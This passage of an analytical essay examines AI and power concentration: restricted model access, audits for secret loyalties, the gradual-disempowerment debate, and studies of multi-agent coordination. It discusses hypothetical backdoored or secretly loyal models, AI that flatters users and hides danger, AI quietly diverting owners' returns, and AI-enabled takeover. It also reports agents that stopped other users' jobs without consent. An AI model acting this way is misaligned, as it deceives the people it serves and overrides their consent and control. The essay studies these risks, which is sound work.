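In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also quotes him as saying that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay in training the next model was a separate decision. During the pause, Anthropic's staff could still use models that the public could not,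 so the protection against misuse also widened the gap between insiders and everyone else.

The outsiders best placed to check Anthropic are evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. They are a more serious check than testers who see only a finished product. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to them voluntarily, and he wants legislation to make every frontier company accept them. Their task is to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. To guard against a coup, they would also need to know what senior executives do with unreleased models.

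Amodei also proposes making companies wait before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, for perhaps 60 to 90 days according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. He offers this as a way to slow down AI that improves itself, but auditors could also use the time to look for a secret loyalty before the model could pass it on. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which leaves much less time for an audit.

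The December case concerned knowledge that models had produced. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

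The obvious reason for secrecy here is that publication could help attackers before defenders had switched to safer encryption. But secrecy confined knowledge of the flaws to some people at two companies and the officials they consulted. The companies had found weaknesses independently, so each could partly check the other. Outside cryptographers could check very little, since the statement did not name an affected algorithm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that official accounts were hard to reconcile, because three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

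Findings are also harder to supervise than models. A company can log every request to a model, but someone who has learned how to break a cipher can use that knowledge elsewhere without leaving a record.

These cases show that developers can quickly replace general access with access for a small group, and that they choose most of that group themselves. The cases are not evidence that anyone at these companies wants to seize power, and each restriction had a plausible safety purpose.

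### Do the safeguards only move power?

Forethought concedes there is a real risk that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards against it. But it argues that removing some safeguards requires more than one party's consent. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and a company that stopped sharing information would harm other powerful people, who could resist. Safeguards that take little of researchers' time are also harder to remove on the pretext of efficiency.

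These replies work best against someone who has to act in public and needs others to cooperate. They work less well in a war or other emergency, when a president could press a company to accept new terms and few people would want to be seen obstructing him. A CEO whose AI systems have already replaced his staff might not need to remove the safeguards openly.

Hadshar raises a different difficulty, that alignment audits may strengthen governments while restraining companies. Audits can stop company executives from planting secret loyalties, but if the government runs them, it learns how the most capable models work and gains a reason to block those it dislikes. Restraints on government can also strengthen companies, as when a contract that lets an AI company refuse certain military uses restrains a president but gives unelected executives a say over the army.

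Some transfers of power are worth making. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports Amodei's proposal to let government block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. He sees "many huge problems" with this power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Amodei would require a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. This would help, but a president who controlled the agency might follow the process and still favour companies that served him.

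Forethought would divide power by letting companies and governments each veto dangerous projects, and by giving the information to the legislature, including the opposition, as well as to the executive. A president gains much less new power from an audit if opposition legislators also see the results than if only his own officials do. On the cryptographic findings, the two companies' statement mentions only "the US government", and federal agencies issued the public warnings.

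## Would spreading AI widely hand control to machines?

Forethought recommends wide access to AI as a guard against coups, but wide access could also intensify the competition behind gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through such competition even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

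"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and his co-authors, uses "alignment" for whole societies as well as for AI systems. It calls an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. People influence this deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence it without trying, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. The paper suggests that this second influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

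In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. People's work therefore earns them most of the money that determines what gets made. If AI does the work, it no longer will. A firm that requires human approval for each decision loses to one that doesn't, and employers must pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions for human workers but not for AI. Even before jobs are automated, the expectation that they will be gives people less reason to spend years learning a skill.

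Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while a shrinking share of the economy responds to their wishes. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs spread by copying, and until now they have depended on living people, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear. David Duvenaud, a co-author, gave 80,000 Hours the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. AI systems could sustain such ideas without human followers, and could test far more versions of a message than people can to find the ones people can't resist. A small early case is "Sydney", the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the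 posts entered the training data of later models, and a little prompting now produces the same persona in other companies' models.

AI might end the state's dependence on its citizens. It might also write and interpret laws too complex for citizens to follow, and help police stop protests before they begin. Duvenaud expects that people living on state payments would have a strong reason to campaign full time for larger ones, which would give governments a motive to shut them out of politics.

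Using one of these systems to repair another can make matters worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people depend for that income on a state that no longer needs them. If the state polices AI-made culture to protect people, it gains power over what they believe. The companies can also spend their profits lobbying against both policies.

### Davidson's reply

This explains fairly well why ordinary people would lose their leverage, but much less well why the last owners and officials would lose theirs. Davidson concentrates on these owners and officials in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

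He agrees that human wages would disappear, but people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition would probably push those wages down towards the cost of the computing power the systems run on, because anyone could make more copies of them. The systems would then have little to save, and governments could tax their earnings. AI might produce most culture, but people would still be the paying audience. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

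Davidson expects a few dozen people to control the leading countries and AI companies. He thinks it unlikely that every human would lose control once developers have solved alignment, because these people could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose it. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single encounter.

Even if the reply is right, most people would still be disempowered, roughly as they would be under Hadshar's oligarchs, and Davidson says so. Someone outside the few dozen might see little difference between the two outcomes, except that in Davidson's there would still be a human to persuade or overthrow.

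### A world with twenty AI companies

Davidson then makes the strongest case he can against his own view. He imagines that about 20 companies develop frontier AI, in rival blocs that include the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East. Hundreds more firms adapt these systems and sell them. The AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and some of the resources it handles go to activities of no value to people. Using it is still worthwhile, because anyone who refuses falls behind.

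People who profit from this adopt beliefs that excuse it. Some decide that AI's projects are as worthwhile as their own or that AI should inherit the future, a view known as successionism. Others stop caring what happens in 20 years. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so sellers spend less on making it truthful. The AI remains accurate where customers can check its answers, which makes its reassurance about the future more believable. A few firms still sell truthful AI, but most people take its warnings as personal attacks. Developers cut research that would make them look bad, and governments tell themselves that racing ahead is responsible. In the end, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that gives them a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of the value elsewhere.

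Stopping this would require agreement among hundreds of executives, owners and officials, some of whom would refuse to deal with people they considered wicked. It would also require trust between AI systems. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to confirm that it would keep a promise. The second country would refuse for fear that the inspecting AI would pass its secrets to the first, and nobody would have verified the inspecting AI either. Among twenty companies, 190 pairs might need such an inspection, compared with three pairs among three companies.

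Davidson also considers the same scenario with alignment solved. Companies could then make truthful AI, but they sell flattering models instead because those sell better, and eventually their own staff rely on them too. The few people who want the truth could use aligned AI to protect their wealth, but they might own less than 1% of the total and would lose any vote about the future.

He finds this more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely. He doubts that culture would change so drastically, partly because big changes often come when an older generation dies, and people in this future may live much longer. AI that has to be truthful where people can check it may also be truthful where they can't, and company employees would want honest models for their own use. If alignment were only partly solved, millions of AI researchers thinking over 100 times faster than people would have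 years to improve it.

His other reason is that he expects fewer people to hold power than in the story, which would make agreement easier. That forecast is plausible, but Forethought's safeguards are meant to prevent that concentration. By Davidson's reasoning, the better they work, the harder coordination becomes. Forethought doesn't ask for 20 developers, though, and a handful might be enough to check one another and still few enough to make a deal.

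### How much misalignment would it take?

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives an argument that supports Davidson on capital. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return, and shares of wealth stay roughly fixed however fast the economy grows. The argument assumes that the advisers pass on everything they earn.

A simple calculation, which is this reference's own illustration and not a forecast, shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose people own all capital at the start, it returns r a year, and everyone reinvests everything. AI intermediaries keep a fraction f of the human owners' returns and invest that for themselves at the same rate. After n years the human share is

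((1 + r(1 − f)) / (1 + r))^n

With an annual return of 20% over 50 years, people end up owning about 66% of all capital if the intermediaries keep 5% of returns, but only 1.3% if they keep half. The human share falls below half once the intermediaries keep more than about 8%. Even with 1.3%, people would be more than 100 times richer than when they started, so they might see little reason to complain.

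This helps explain why the two sides talk past each other about alignment. In a comment on Davidson's notes, Kulveit said the danger remains even if AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes without egregious mistakes. Davidson replied that with such AI he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. A developer might well approve a system that lost 8% of its customers' returns in ways nobody traced, and over a lifetime the loss would matter. But the formula assumes the loss stays constant for 50 years. Davidson expects people to use AI to find and stop such losses, while Kulveit expects competition to keep creating them. If the money went to the AI companies' shareholders, the result would be concentration among humans.

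### What ownership and office would be worth

The formula also equates ownership with control. Kulveit disputes this, since property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson answered that this is already true. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If nobody earned wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

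Kulveit also doubts that people who keep formal power will keep real power. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. Duvenaud's comparison with the English aristocracy, which Wiblin uses to introduce their interview, avoids this objection. The aristocrats owned land, had political connections and could see industry growing, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. But that wealth went to other people, so the example is better evidence that one elite can replace another than that humans can lose control.

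Kulveit argues that consumers can't restrain culture in the way Davidson expects, because culture shapes what consumers want. He points to anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, that he says influence Elon Musk's thinking. Davidson replies that humans would own the AI that produced culture, but that may not help much. Duvenaud notes that people already make clickbait they know to be worthless, for viewers who regret watching it, because better material gets fewer views. Giving each producer an aligned AI would not change this incentive.

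One of Kulveit's co-authors thought even leaders could lose out if they accepted a bargain to stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI is free to do anything. Each leader who accepts gains an advantage now and puts pressure on the rest. Davidson thought this scenario depended on misaligned AI, since otherwise a leader could hand over control to an AI that represented him. The co-author disagreed, because a leader can knowingly trade the distant future for an advantage now. The co-author also expected safer AI to perform worse, so competitors would avoid it even if they knew how to build it.

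The sharpest disagreement is about whom a government's AI would serve. Kulveit expects it to serve the institution rather than the person in charge, who he thinks often serves the institution more than controls it. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't protect the state's citizens as it is supposed to. These are good questions, but safeguards against coups make it harder to count on officials changing the AI's goals. AI that refuses a president's improper orders could also stop a president who wanted to take back control for good reasons, unless the law gave someone a workable way to do it.

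### A personal AI for everyone

If institutions will have powerful AI, one answer is to give every citizen an AI to represent them. The *Gradual Disempowerment* paper itself recommends developing these representatives. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, says they would help a little but not enough.

Companies and governments would also have AI representatives, and could afford to run them on much more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better-paid legal team, but its members are human and he might outwit them. He would have less chance using a cheap model against the best one available. A company's AI systems could also share information and plans freely, while millions of personal ones would pursue different goals. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to keeping its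 citizens powerful.

One reader replied to Kulveit's post that the most reckless owners would pull ahead because they would supervise their AI the least. That reader preferred a government-run assembly in which every citizen had an equally capable representative. Another reader thought personal AI systems could coordinate much better than human negotiators if the systems shared some values. Duvenaud is less sure that governments would allow this. Governments have good reasons to stop AI from helping terrorists, but they might also stop it from organising an effective protest, and keep unrestricted versions for themselves. They would face the same temptation under Forethought's graded sharing.

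Kulveit's research group had begun experiments on how AI systems of unequal power bargain, but cut them back for lack of money. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied the related case where the agents are equally capable but serve different people. They gave a group's requests either to one coordinator serving everybody or to a team with a separate agent for each user. All 77 scenarios involved something scarce. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers tried to get fixes into a release before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed joint orders or bookings. Each request was well within the ability of current models.

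The teams did worse in all four settings, even when their agents could send each other messages. These are the average results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, of patients handled successfully:

| Setting | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
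| Clinic | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents failed in mundane ways. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 never did. In the joint orders, agents nearly always sent the important request to the agent that ended up paying, but that agent often paid before reading it.

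Simple rules fixed much of this. When the researchers reran failed orders with payment blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. With clearer instructions, the clinic teams overtook the coordinator. Telling a lead agent to put the most valuable jobs first had the same effect for computing budgets in groups of four and eight.

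The experiment measures how well agents share a budget or a calendar, not whether people keep control of an economy. But it does give reason to doubt that capable personal agents will coordinate well just because each serves its user. The repairs support Kulveit's view that representatives need an institution around them, but also Davidson's view that people can fix such problems once they see them. Paliskara and colleagues warn that unplanned meetings between people's agents won't always have a lead agent. If there is one, somebody has to choose its instructions.

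Personal agents may also be too alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads after a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any single agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way but did not get stuck. If most personal AIs came from a few models, giving millions of people their own AI would add less independent judgment than the number of users suggests.

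### Is handing over control bad, and could people reverse it?

Some critics question whether losing control would be a harm. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett argued that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He noted that the aristocracy also lost influence through economic progress, and that few people regret it.

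Davidson's defence of handoff is narrower. He compares human decision-making in a world of superhuman AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks what matters is whether people would have wanted the results. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that people would lose the ability to direct resources towards their own ends, an enormous loss even if they lived comfortably. A patient who lets a better surgeon operate gives up very little, because he can choose another surgeon next time. But if people hand over an army or a legislature and nobody can take it back, a mistake about what the AI values would be permanent. Barnett's argument doesn't depend on reversibility, since he would accept a future that people no longer controlled if it were good enough for whoever lived in it.

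Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A coup might leave no time to respond, but slow harm would be visible, and by then people would understand it better and have powerful AI to help. If everyone were losing, everyone would have a strong reason to act. This is a sensible way to choose between research topics when few people work on either. It is less reassuring as a prediction, because in Davidson's own scenario people see the harm and explain it away. "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring now, for example by tracking AI's share of output and how many major corporate decisions AI makes, since growth and rising incomes could hide the loss of human influence.

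Duvenaud doubts that seeing a problem coming is enough to prevent it. Many people foresaw the First World War, and their efforts to prevent it sometimes contributed to it. He also expects gradual disempowerment to end suddenly. People would slowly lose control of the state until much of the military ran on AI, and then a coup or some new kind of cartel would take whatever control they had left. If so, the time to respond would run out well before the gradual harm was complete.
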